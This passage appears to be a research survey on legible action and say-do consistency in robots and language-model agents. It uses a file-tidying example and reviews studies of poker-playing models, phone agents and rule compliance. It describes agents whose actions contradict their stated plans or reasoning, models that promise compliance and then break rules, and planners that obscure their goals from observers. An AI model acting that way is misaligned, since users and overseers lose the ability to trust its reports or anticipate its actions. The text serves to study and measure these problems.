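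Participants also rated the legible motion as matching their expectations at least as well as the predictable motion did. That seems to have been hindsight. When 16 other people watched the videos with no task to do, about 70% said the predictable motion matched their expectations better. If users of software agents also judge in hindsight, a survey asking whether the agent "did what you expected" may mostly measure whether the job went smoothly.

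The robot's third style of motion came from a planner that only avoided collisions, and the robot wandered. People read intentions into its movement anyway. One said the robot had "tricked me", and another thought it was searching before it chose. Observers will evidently find a purpose in actions that don't express one, which is a reason to be careful with explanations that come easily from reading a log.

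Inferring a goal early helps a supervisor only if she then steps in when she should. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm placing coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push it towards the right hole when they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded on 75% of trials for half the participants and on 25% for the other half. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

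When the motion was legible or predictable, people were more sensitive to errors by the good robot than by the bad one. They also withheld corrections the bad robot needed and gave the good robot unnecessary ones. The researchers had expected the opposite in both cases. So even when an action plainly shows where the agent is heading, the agent's track record affects whether people intervene, and not always sensibly.

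### Words compared with motion

The robot was silent in all these experiments. Chakraborti and colleagues describe legible behaviour as a way of signalling when explicit communication is unwanted, and note that the planners they surveyed could have used speech instead in the opening steps of a plan. This raises the question of how well movement conveys a goal compared with speech.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* directly compares ways for a robot to signal its next action. The researchers made 78 short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, in four situations: at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian and starting to move. Spot gave no signal in some videos, while in others it leaned, gestured or crouched, showed indicator lights, displayed a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT", or spoke the phrase aloud. Each of 210 people watched ten videos online, chose the robot's next action from six options,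 and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body motion | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Words were much more effective than body motion. Body motion tripled the share of correct answers but lowered average confidence from about 4.7 to 4.2, while speech and text raised confidence above 5.5. Adding a matching signal to the words made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. Differences in trust were not statistically reliable.

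This is good evidence for one premise of the redundancy argument, that people understand a clear statement of intent. It can't support the premises that the statement is accurate and that the agent follows through, because the researchers built both into the test. The display showed participants the answer to the question they were then asked, and their predictions counted as correct if they matched the display.

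The comparison also favoured words because the display was large and clearly visible in every video, viewers had nothing else to look at, and the researchers designed the body movements by hand without optimising them for legibility. They acknowledge that online video may overstate how well explicit signals work in person.

In some videos the robot's signals conflicted, for instance when a text said it would turn right while its body turned left. Viewers' confidence fell more when body and words disagreed than when two explicit signals did, but in both cases it stayed at or above the level for no signal. The analysis of these videos covers confidence and trust but not which signal people believed, which is what someone comparing an agent's message with its log would most want to know.

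### Which intent to show, and to whom

A robot can make its goal clear without giving the observer the information she needs. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) showed this in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. In their study, 45 people walked up and down a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot travelled the other way. The robot used five controllers in turn. One made the robot's destination legible. Three made its passing side legible; one of these kept to a side picked at random, and the other two adapted to the person in different ways. The fifth was not designed to signal anything.

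The destination was the wrong thing to signal, because the robot could only be going to the far end of the hallway. The clearest way to signal it was to drive straight down the middle, which is also the most predictable path. People rated the controller that did this 4.62 out of 9 for competence, compared with 5.75 and 5.66 for the two that adapted. It also made people change speed more abruptly than any controller that signalled a side.

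The researchers then used recorded movements to calculate how long before the closest point of each encounter the robot and the person were on course to pass safely. The figure was 0.08 seconds when the robot signalled its destination, 0.28 seconds when it signalled nothing, and between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds when it signalled a side for passing. The researchers chose this measure after finding that the five controllers didn't differ reliably on a direct question about how easily people could tell where the robot was going.

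Part of the adaptive controllers' advantage may come from moving out of the person's way, not just from signalling. The controller that picked a side at random is a better test of signalling, because it often picked the side that people didn't favour. It still settled encounters about a second earlier than the robot that signalled nothing, although people rated the two as equally competent.

This result applies to software better than the timings do, because it concerns what the observer is trying to find out. Like the robot driving down the middle of the hallway, an agent whose commands all plainly serve "tidying" shows the user only what she already knew when she made the request.

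In a second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The researchers tested the two adaptive controllers and the one that signalled nothing. They model inattention as a lower rationality parameter, which leaves the observer less certain of any goal. They predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more, but the benefit was about the same size with and without distraction, and distracted people rated the controllers similarly.

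Their movements did, however. Encounters with the two adaptive controllers were settled 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds for the silent one. People seem to have responded to the signal without realizing it.

We shouldn't expect the same of someone whose agent is running in another window. The distracted walkers still had a robot coming towards them and could adjust their path without stopping to think, but a command in a log has no effect on a user who isn't reading it. An early command that reveals the agent's aim helps her only if the agent waits long enough for her to see it.

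## Legible planning in classical AI domains

An observer can measure how far a robot's arm strays from the direct route, but a series of commands has no physical length. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance, instead count the actions or add up the effort assigned to each one. They can then use a log of an agent's actions to calculate, as roboticists do for movement, how much effort the agent would have wasted if it were pursuing each possible goal.

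### Inferring a goal from a plan

Classical planning makes strong simplifying assumptions: every action has one certain outcome, the planner knows the full state of the world, and nothing changes except through the plan (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026, *Planning as Goal Recognition*). A problem consists of facts that can be true or false, a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

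The tidying job fits this form if we leave out most of its detail:

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | none | agent knows the contents | nothing |
| `mkdir` | none | archive folder exists | nothing |
| `mv` | archive folder exists, reports in old folder | reports in archive | reports in old folder |
| `rm` | reports in old folder | reports deleted | reports in old folder |

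The shortest plan for the goal "reports in archive" is `mkdir` and then `mv`, while the shortest plan for "reports deleted" is `rm` alone.

Goal recognition starts from the actions and works back to the goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), showed that an ordinary planning program can do this. For each possible goal *G*, the program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* in the right order, and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If these cost *c(G, O)* and *c(G, Ō)*, the likelihood of the observations is

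$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\beta\,[\,c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O)\,]\bigr)}$$

where β again sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability for each goal.

Suppose that β is 1, every action costs 1 and the user initially thinks archiving and deleting are equally likely. If the agent lists the files, it takes one more action than either goal requires. The likelihood is 0.27 under both goals, so the user learns nothing about which one the agent has. If the agent creates the archive folder first, the likelihood under archiving is 1, because every archiving plan requires that step. Under deleting it is 0.27, because going straight to `rm` would have taken one fewer action. The probability of archiving therefore rises to 0.79.

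This comparison can distinguish between goals that a simple measure of waste cannot. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. Three possible goals lie above it, one straight ahead and the others to the left and right. Moving up wastes no steps for any of them. But an agent heading for the goal straight ahead would have needed a longer route to avoid moving up, while an agent heading for either of the others could have started sideways without adding any steps. The goal straight ahead therefore becomes the most likely.

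The method also tolerates some inefficiency in the agent's actions. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier version accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it. If an agent wandered slightly while crossing a grid, that version would have rejected every goal. The newer version ranks the goals and identifies the right one as the agent approaches it.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the program in six domains by giving it samples of the actions in hidden plans. Given 30% of the actions, it ranked the true goal likeliest, alone or tied, in every problem from five domains and in 93% of problems from the sixth. Computing exact plan costs was slow, however. In a domain where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, each problem took about 21 minutes. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but with it the program ranked the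 true goal likeliest only half the time in that domain.

### Choosing actions for their effect on an observer

An agent that can predict what an observer will infer can also choose its actions to influence that inference. MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, call this transparent planning. At each step, their program searches ahead through possible sequences of actions and works out what the observer would believe after each one. It prefers sequences that keep the observer close to certain of the true goal, takes the first action of the best sequence, and searches again. It stops when the observer would consider the true goal clearly more likely than the others, which with two possible goals means at least 75% to 25%.

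The agent doesn't have to make progress on its task while it makes its goal clear. In one example, a robot is stacking blocks to spell BASH, and the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The efficient first move for both words is to put the H on the table. The robot picks up the S instead, which makes sense only for BASH, and builds ASH on top of the B. It then has to take the stack apart to put the B where it belongs. If the observer still seems unsure, the robot can put the A back on and take it off again. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which an adult with full hands kept bumping into a closed cupboard until a toddler understood that he wanted to put something inside.

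They tested the program in nine domains against LAMA, a planner that simply pursues its goal. When the simulated observer inferred goals from costs, as Ramírez and Geffner describe, the transparent planner made its goal clear in 44% to 85% as many steps as LAMA, depending on the domain. A second observer judged goals by landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. The transparent planner had not planned for this observer and needed 96% to 192% as many steps as LAMA, because its signaling delayed the landmarks.

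That result points to a risk in designing software agents to act legibly. If an agent is wrong about how its user reads a log, trying to be clear can leave her worse informed than if it had just done the job.

MacNally and colleagues first consider having the agent state its goal. They argue for acting transparently because verbal communication isn't always workable. Both sides need to understand the same protocol, and what a person can follow depends on her language, culture and training. Someone supervising a team of robots also couldn't follow their announcements if they all spoke at once.

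Little of this case applies when the agent writes fluent English. The user no longer needs to learn a protocol, though she may still lack the training to follow a technical message. Someone running ten agents may still be overloaded, but legible commands won't solve that. A supervisor can take in the movements of several robots at a glance, whereas ten action logs give her more text to read, and they are harder to follow than ten announcements. Legible commands would help her only if a program read the logs for her. MacNally and colleagues don't discuss whether the agent's statement would be true, which is the reason for legible action that fluency doesn't weaken.

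### Trading length for legibility

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, require the agent to reach its goal as well as reveal it. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate 50, 100 or 200 different plans that all achieve the true goal. The planning program does this by repeatedly forbidding the plans it has already found.
2. Translate each plan into the observer's model of the task. If she can see that the agent moved something but not what it moved, the translated action leaves that detail out.
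3. Score every prefix of the plan: the first action, the first two, and so on to the end. The score is higher the closer the observer's beliefs would be to certainty about the true goal. The plan's legibility is the average of these scores.
4. Subtract a penalty, γ, for each action in the plan, and choose the plan with the highest total.

The observer in step 3 measures waste by dividing the lowest cost of achieving a goal by the lowest cost of achieving it with a plan that includes the observed actions. In the tidying job, listing the files adds one action to either plan. The ratio is therefore 2/3 for archiving, which otherwise takes two actions, and 1/2 for deleting, which otherwise takes one. The listing would count slightly in favour of archiving just because archiving takes longer.

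Persiani and Hellström ran the algorithm on ten problems from each of nine domains, with four possible goals in each problem. For an observer who sees everything, the legibility and length of the chosen plans, as multiples of the cheapest plan's, were as follows in six of the domains:

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
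| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are ratios of scores, so 3.08 doesn't mean that an observer is three times as likely to guess right. How much legibility the extra actions add varies greatly by domain. In the ferry domain, plans scored 58% higher on legibility with 30% more actions, while in the grid domain they scored 3% higher with 35% more.

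The longest plans came from loops. In logistics and blocks-world, the agent could keep raising its score by repeating actions that suited its true goal better than the other goals. Averaging over prefixes probably encourages this, because every extra step taken after the goal is clear adds another high score. A tidying agent that followed the same rule might create the archive folder, remove it and create it again. The algorithm's observer can't conclude that such an agent has malfunctioned, as the manager watching the office robot could, so the agent's score doesn't drop when it behaves strangely.

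The length penalty, γ, removes most of the extra length. In logistics, a γ of 0.01 cut plans from more than three times the minimum length to 17% above it, and they were still 43% more legible than the optimal plan. The same setting left blocks-world plans at two and a half times the minimum length. With a γ of 0.1, plans were within 3% of the minimum length in every domain, but the largest gain in legibility was only 8%. A designer would therefore have to tune the penalty for each kind of task.

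Intrusion detection, which models attacks on computers, is the closest of these domains to an agent issuing commands. The algorithm found nothing to improve there unless the observer missed some of the agent's actions. The goals may already have been clear from the ordinary plans, since Ramírez and Geffner's program identified them easily. Another possible reason is that there are few ways to carry out each attack, which leaves the planner little choice. MacNally and colleagues' planner convinced a cost-based observer in 77% of the steps that LAMA needed in this domain, but it was free to stop working on the task while it did so.

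The observers in both studies were programs that infer goals in much the way the planners assume. Neither group showed its plans to people, and both left it to future work to test whether people infer goals similarly.

### Uncertain outcomes and hidden goals

An agent can't count on its actions having the effects it planned, because commands fail, servers time out and other people edit the same files. *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) extends legible planning to actions with uncertain outcomes. It treats the observer's beliefs as part of the agent's situation and rewards the agent for bringing those beliefs closer to the truth. The best action then depends on what the observer already believes as well as on the state of the world.

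In one example, a robot that drops one block in ten has the goal of spelling ARMS, and the observer thinks it may be spelling RAMS. The robot first puts the R on top of the A. This is inefficient for ARMS, but it makes RAMS even harder to reach. A software agent could do something similar by giving up its access to a delete tool before it starts work. That would be much stronger evidence than an empty archive folder, because it would be harder for the agent to reverse.

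Miura and Zilberstein also point out that the most legible behaviour can be arbitrarily bad at the task itself. They imagine a driver who speeds up towards a junction to show that he isn't going to yield. If he considers only legibility, he may not slow down even when the car in front of him does. They therefore restrict the agent at every step to actions whose expected value is within a fixed amount of the best available. Unlike a penalty on the length of the whole plan, this limit rules out any single disastrous action, provided the agent has estimated the values correctly.

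A planner that can make a goal clear needs little change to hide it. As Persiani and Hellström describe it, a 2019 planner by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati lets every candidate goal influence the search for a plan. The plan reveals or obscures the true goal depending on how the designer weights these influences. The same researchers later allowed for a friendly observer and a hostile one watching at once. A plan can be clear to one and obscure to the other because the two may see different things. For example, a company might want its agent's log to show the user which files the agent is moving, while someone who can see only the network traffic learns nothing.

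Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, likewise let an agent plan around an observer's inferences for many purposes. The designer can reward the observer's certainty about the agent's true goal to get legible behaviour, or the observer's uncertainty to get obscure behaviour. An agent's skill at predicting what its user will infer is therefore no evidence that it is using that skill to inform her.

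### Planners that can also talk

Sometimes an observer finds a plan strange because she is wrong about the world. The agent can then behave as she expects, even if that is inefficient, or it can do what is best and explain why. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that weighs these options against each other. It chooses a plan π and an explanation *E* to minimise

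$$|E|+\alpha\,\bigl(C(\pi)-C^*\bigr)$$

where |*E*| is the number of facts the agent has to explain, *C(π)* is the cost of the plan and *C\** is the cost of the best plan. The explanation must correct enough of the observer's beliefs for the plan to look optimal to her. When α is zero, the agent does whatever needs least explaining. When α is high, it follows its own best plan and explains as much as it has to.

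In one scenario, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander who has an old map. Rubble blocks the route she expects. The robot can clear some rubble and take a similar route, which means explaining one change to the map, or it can go through a gap in a collapsed wall, which means explaining three changes.

Chakraborti and colleagues turned this scenario into a game in which 27 people judged whether each plan was the best available. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and gave up 5 to see an explanation.

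| Type of plan | Average facts explained | Average plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 |

Doing without explanations nearly tripled the cost of the plan. People asked for explanations of the compromise plans about as often as for the robot's best plans, because both looked wrong on the people's maps. The compromise therefore made explanations shorter but not less frequent. Even when the plan was exactly what their map implied, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers had warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, which encouraged caution, but people also aren't perfect planners and may not recognise the best route.

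If explanations take almost no effort to produce, as is the case for a language model, this formula favours acting efficiently and explaining the action. This is close to the redundancy argument and relies on a similar assumption, since the planner updates its model of the observer as though she reads and believes every explanation. The formula also omits the effort of reading, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with a human observer in mind, extends this balance between communication and behaviour to other measures of interpretability.

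Persiani and Hellström describe a robot that both states its goal and acts legibly. The robot is searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. At the start of the mission, it tells her which room it is going to. It then takes a less efficient route over some obstacles to stay away from the other rooms, so that its movements continue to indicate its goal.

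The example is only an illustration, and its observer model seems to leave out the announcement, because the commander still treats every room as a possible destination. Suppose there are four rooms, and the robot is four times as likely to make the detour if it is going to the right room than if it is going to any other. The detour raises the confidence of a commander who has heard nothing from 25% to 57%. If she has heard the announcement and is already 97% confident in it, the detour raises her confidence to 99%, which hardly justifies climbing over obstacles. But if she is only 70% confident, perhaps because the robot has changed its plans before, the detour raises her confidence to 90%.

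A planner can account for this kind of doubt from the start. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) let an agent send messages as it moves, but they penalise each message, and the observer treats it as possibly false. In their maze, the agent's first moves make two of five goals unlikely. It then sends "green" and "square", which together point to one of the remaining three. With the settings in their experiments, a message favours a goal it fits over one it doesn't by four to one. Creating the archive folder first in the tidying job favoured archiving by a little under four to one.

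A stated intent can also settle questions that actions leave open. In another of their examples, a robot sorts rubbish, but its arm sometimes drops things in the wrong bin. When a bottle lands in the trash bin, an observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot thinks bottles belong there. If the robot says which bin it was aiming for, the observer knows which fault to correct.

In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) combine two of their earlier studies, in which an agent estimates what an observer believes by using a copy of its own model with different probabilities. In the study of silent behaviour, they trained agents to cross tunnels while walking on cells of a particular colour, then rewarded them for avoiding colours that would suggest a different aim. At the strongest setting, legibility rose 1.7-fold, but the share of tunnels the agents completed without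 hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. At a much weaker setting, legibility rose 1.46-fold and the share was 96%.

In the other study, *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025), a robot chooses which of its planned actions to say aloud. It scores a set of actions *o* by

$$\log P(o\mid \pi_R)-\log \mathbb{E}\,[P(o\mid \pi)]$$

where π<sub>R</sub> is its real plan and the average runs over all the plans that the listener thinks possible. The score is high for actions that belong to the real plan and to few others. Suppose the tidying agent's user thinks that it will either list the files and archive them or list the files and delete them. "I'll list the files" scores zero, because it is true of both plans. "I'll move the reports to the archive" is true of only one, so it tells her everything she wanted to know.

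Persiani and Hellström compared this method with reciting the plan forwards and backwards. In tests on standard planning domains, the most informative actions were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal. These tend to come late in the plan, so reciting it backwards was nearly as good for the first one or two actions, and reciting it forwards was consistently worse.

They also asked people to imagine meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and to guess its goal as it described its plan. When the robot described the steps in plan order, it began with "I will navigate to the central corridor." When it used the informative method, it began with "I will grab a red circle", and people worked out the goal much sooner. A preamble that states only the first step, as OpenAI recommends to developers, follows plan order but stops after one action. To tell the user the goal of the job,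 the agent would do better to name the step that completes it.

The formula gives any false statement a score of minus infinity, so a robot that follows it never announces an action it doesn't plan to take. But the robot calculates the score by checking each statement against its real plan, which the listener can't see.

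## Say-do consistency and how to measure it

Say-do consistency is agreement between what an agent announces and what it does, which a user can check afterward even though she can't see the agent's real plan. An agent is consistent with an announcement if its action log, over a set period, contains the actions it committed to and none that it ruled out. The actions needn't be wise, so an agent that announces it will delete the only copy of a file and then deletes it is consistent.

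To measure say-do consistency, a researcher has to decide which statement to use, which record shows the action, what counts as a match, and how much time and new information may come between the statement and the action. These decisions can affect the score more than the agent's behaviour does.

### Four choices that change the verdict

Suppose the tidying agent first writes, "I'll tidy up the old reports." It lists the files and then writes, "I'll move last year's reports to an archive and delete nothing." It creates the archive folder and moves the PDF files into it. Then it runs `rm -r reports/2025` to clear away the old folder, which still holds four drafts in another format. It finishes with "I've archived last year's reports." Whether it kept its word depends on how we check. The last three rows below use the second message as the stated intent.

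| Choice | It kept its word if | It broke its word if |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | the first message counts | the second message counts |
| Record | we check the closing message | we check the action log |
| Match | the log only has to contain the move | the log must also contain no deletion |
| Time | we stop checking after the move | we check to the end of the job |

A vague statement like "I'll tidy up" is easy to keep, so a developer could raise an agent's consistency score by having it say less. An agent that announces nothing can't be scored. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure divergence from the plan in only 2,646 of the 5,475 coding sessions that had an action log, because they recovered no stated plan from the rest. Some agents kept a task list and also described their plans in prose, but the two overlapped little (0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1). The task list usually came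 early and followed the user's request, while the prose was written after the agent had read some code and covered only the next few steps, so an agent could easily keep to one and not the other.

The log is a more reliable record of what the agent did than its closing message, but the checker has to read the results of commands as well as the commands themselves, since a failed `mv` command does not move any files.

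For the match, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the longest series of planned steps that appears in the log in the planned order. If *P* is the plan and *L* the log, divergence is

$$\text{Div}(P,L)=1-\frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

where LCS is the length of that series. If the plan is "move the reports" and the log contains a listing, a new folder, a move and a deletion, divergence is zero. The deletion doesn't count because it is an extra step, not a missing one. This is a reasonable way to find out how much of a plan an agent carried out, but it would miss a broken promise to delete nothing.

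Other measures are narrower. In *CURA* (2026), a system of alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen, a say-do gap occurs when an agent says in its reasoning that it is changing strategy but then repeats one of its previous three actions. Clicks count as the same if their positions round to the same point on a 50-pixel grid, so clicking a different button nearby can count as a repetition.

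The delay between stating an intention and acting on it matters because an agent that acts immediately has no chance to forget. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests agents after a delay, in a simulated week where they must carry out deferred tasks at the right moment while busy with something else. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missing a task and acting when none is due.

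### Stated decisions at the poker table

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. In the relevant runs, the models reasoned in text, wrote a line stating their decision, and then gave the action in a form the simulator could execute. Wang compared the action with the stated decision using two programs, one that inferred the decision from phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and another that extracted it from the decision line.

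| Model | Disagreement when guessed from free text | Disagreement when read from the decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few cases | 1.4% |

Most of the apparent inconsistency came from errors in the first program, which treated the last phrase it recognised as the model's decision. Models often mention options they then reject, and that last phrase was often one of them. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

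However, the low rates come from very favourable conditions, because the model wrote its decision immediately before its action, in the same response. They are good evidence that a model can turn a decision it has just written into the matching action, but weak evidence that an agent will keep to a plan over an hour's work. Wang also had to exclude the 38% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses that left out the decision line.

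The larger failures came earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. To find them, Wang had models write out their *equity*, which is roughly their chance of winning, and their *pot odds*, which are the share of the final pot that they would have to pay to stay in. A player who must pay 10 to stay in for a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The models then wrote down a rule and a decision. In one hand, Haiku wrote the following:

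| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Equity | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call |
| Decision | Call |

Under this rule, Haiku should have raised with any equity above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, and it had almost twice that. It said its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. If it then called, the call would match that explanation and pass a say-do check.

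In this test, Haiku's play differed from what the same rule prescribed under simulated odds in 38% of decisions. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. Haiku had badly misjudged its equity in 37.8% of them, and another 28.8% were close calls. The remaining 33.4%, or 218 errors, were like the hand above, and in 99.5% of those Haiku was more cautious than its rule. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such mistakes from 13.9% of all decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely made these mistakes, which accounted for 8.4% of its errors. It more often misjudged its equity.

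The prompt supplied the rule, so Haiku may have copied it without adopting it. Calling with a doubtful hand against several opponents can also be sensible poker. Still, this example shows that an agent can contradict its written reasoning even while doing exactly what it said it would.

Poker also makes it unusually easy to turn a decision into an action, because the player only picks from a few words, while an agent using a phone has to find the right button on the screen. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, compared phone agents' reasoning and actions with the correct action at each step. In 14 of 18 pairings of a model with a test set, correct reasoning followed by a wrong action was more common than wrong reasoning followed by a correct action. Correct reasoning was still followed by a wrong action in over 10% of steps with the largest model they tested,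 at 72 billion parameters.

This is nearly the opposite of the poker result, though some of the difference may come from measurement. Dong and colleagues used another model to infer which action each piece of reasoning implied. They checked its inferences against human judgements, but only on examples where two people had agreed. Their method also can't detect a mismatch when the reasoning and the action are both wrong, because it compares them with the correct answer instead of with each other.

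### Reasoning, belief and action

Reasoning is *faithful* if it causes the decision that follows it. Faithful reasoning can still be bad. Haiku's doubts about its hand, for example, may well have caused its call. An agent can also do what it said it would do when its reasoning is unfaithful. Suppose the tidying agent archives everything out of a habit acquired in training, but writes that company policy requires it. If it announces that it will archive the reports and then does, it is consistent, even though its stated reason didn't affect what it did.

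A reader can check consistency by comparing the announcement with the log, but to check faithfulness, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the decision changes too. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. They gave the model one situation together with reasoning it had written for another, then asked it to choose a move. The reasoning text clearly influenced its choice, because on average it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that situation.

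They also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning to see which move it would make. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. When the text stated a final choice, the preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens (a few hundred words) earlier. In Charness's experiment, messages were much less informative when the senders had already chosen their move. Language models may often have already chosen when they announce something, although choosing a single move on a grid is very different from planning a whole job.

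Okcu and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the model acted on what it represented about its surroundings. They estimated its beliefs by training classifiers on its internal activations, and estimated how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The *belief-action gap* is the value that the agent gives up, by these estimates, when it takes action *a*:

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,[g(s_{a'})]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,[g(s_a)]$$

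Here *q* is its estimated belief about the current situation *s*, and *g(s<sub>a</sub>)* is the value of the situation that action *a* leads to. Suppose the tidying agent is 80% sure that the folder holds the only copies. Archiving is worth 10 either way, and deleting is worth 12 if other copies exist and nothing if they don't. Deleting therefore has an expected value of 2.4, compared with 10 for archiving, so if the agent deletes the reports anyway, the gap is 7.6.

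Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. The classifiers located the model's position less precisely after reasoning, so a sharper estimate of its surroundings doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap. But the gap depends on a rough estimate of what the model values, which predicted only 29% of moves in new positions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted this estimate separately for each condition, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

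Three individual moves are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved into a wall, even though it correctly said the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. They selected these cases because they were failures, so we can't tell how common the problem is. But if a user asks the tidying agent whether these are the only copies and it correctly says "yes", the user shouldn't assume it will take this into account before deleting anything.

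An agent's actions can also contain information that its statements leave out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose an action. Among patients given the same probability, the models' choices helped to predict who was ill, though only slightly for the strongest models. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information, then among patients given a 30% chance, those it chose to treat should be no more likely to be ill than the others. The result is weak evidence against the sufficiency premise of the redundancy argument, because a stated belief can be sincere and still incomplete.

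### Asking an agent to commit itself

Companies often replace the model inside an agent while keeping its instructions and stored memories, and they may want to check that it will still follow the rules. The obvious check is to ask it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how much the answer is worth, using three open-weight models and workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Each run had three stages:

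1. The researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. They described a situation and had it choose from several options, only some of which followed the rules. Most versions added pressure, such as an urgent deadline or a manager's demand.
3. They challenged its choice and recorded what it decided in the end.

A separate model rated the stage 1 commitment on a scale of 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rules. All three models scored 4 or 5 in every run. With their usual instructions and memories, they then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs (Gemma 4), 5.5% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and 6.2% (GLM-5.3-Flash).

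These agents mostly did what they said, but asking them didn't help to identify the exceptions, because every agent made the promise whether or not it later kept it. When the researchers removed the added persona and memories, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, but it still expressed strong commitment every time.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a more specific question, which might have worked better. The "deed" was a multiple-choice answer, not a tool call, so the results may not carry over to agents with real tools. As Tang and colleagues note, other researchers have studied agents that agree to instructions about how to work and then break them. Researchers have also studied agents whose text is safer than their tool calls.

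### Justified revision

New information can be a good reason for an agent to abandon its stated plan. Suppose an agent tidying a user's files announces that it will archive all of last year's reports, lists them, and sees that someone edited three of them yesterday. It leaves those three where they are. The user would probably want this, but a simple comparison of the announcement with the log would count it as a failure.

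Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it, because an agent can reconsider an intention and keep it. An agent that reconsidered constantly would waste effort and might never finish anything complicated, while one that never did would ignore important changes. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For example, it could check the dates in a file listing, which it already has.

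An agent that changes its plan still needs to tell the user. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) explain why with the example of two drivers in convoy, where one leads the other until the second knows his way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the route, he has to stop leading, but he shouldn't just speed off. They argue that a team member who privately discovers that a shared goal is impossible or already achieved becomes committed to letting the others know.

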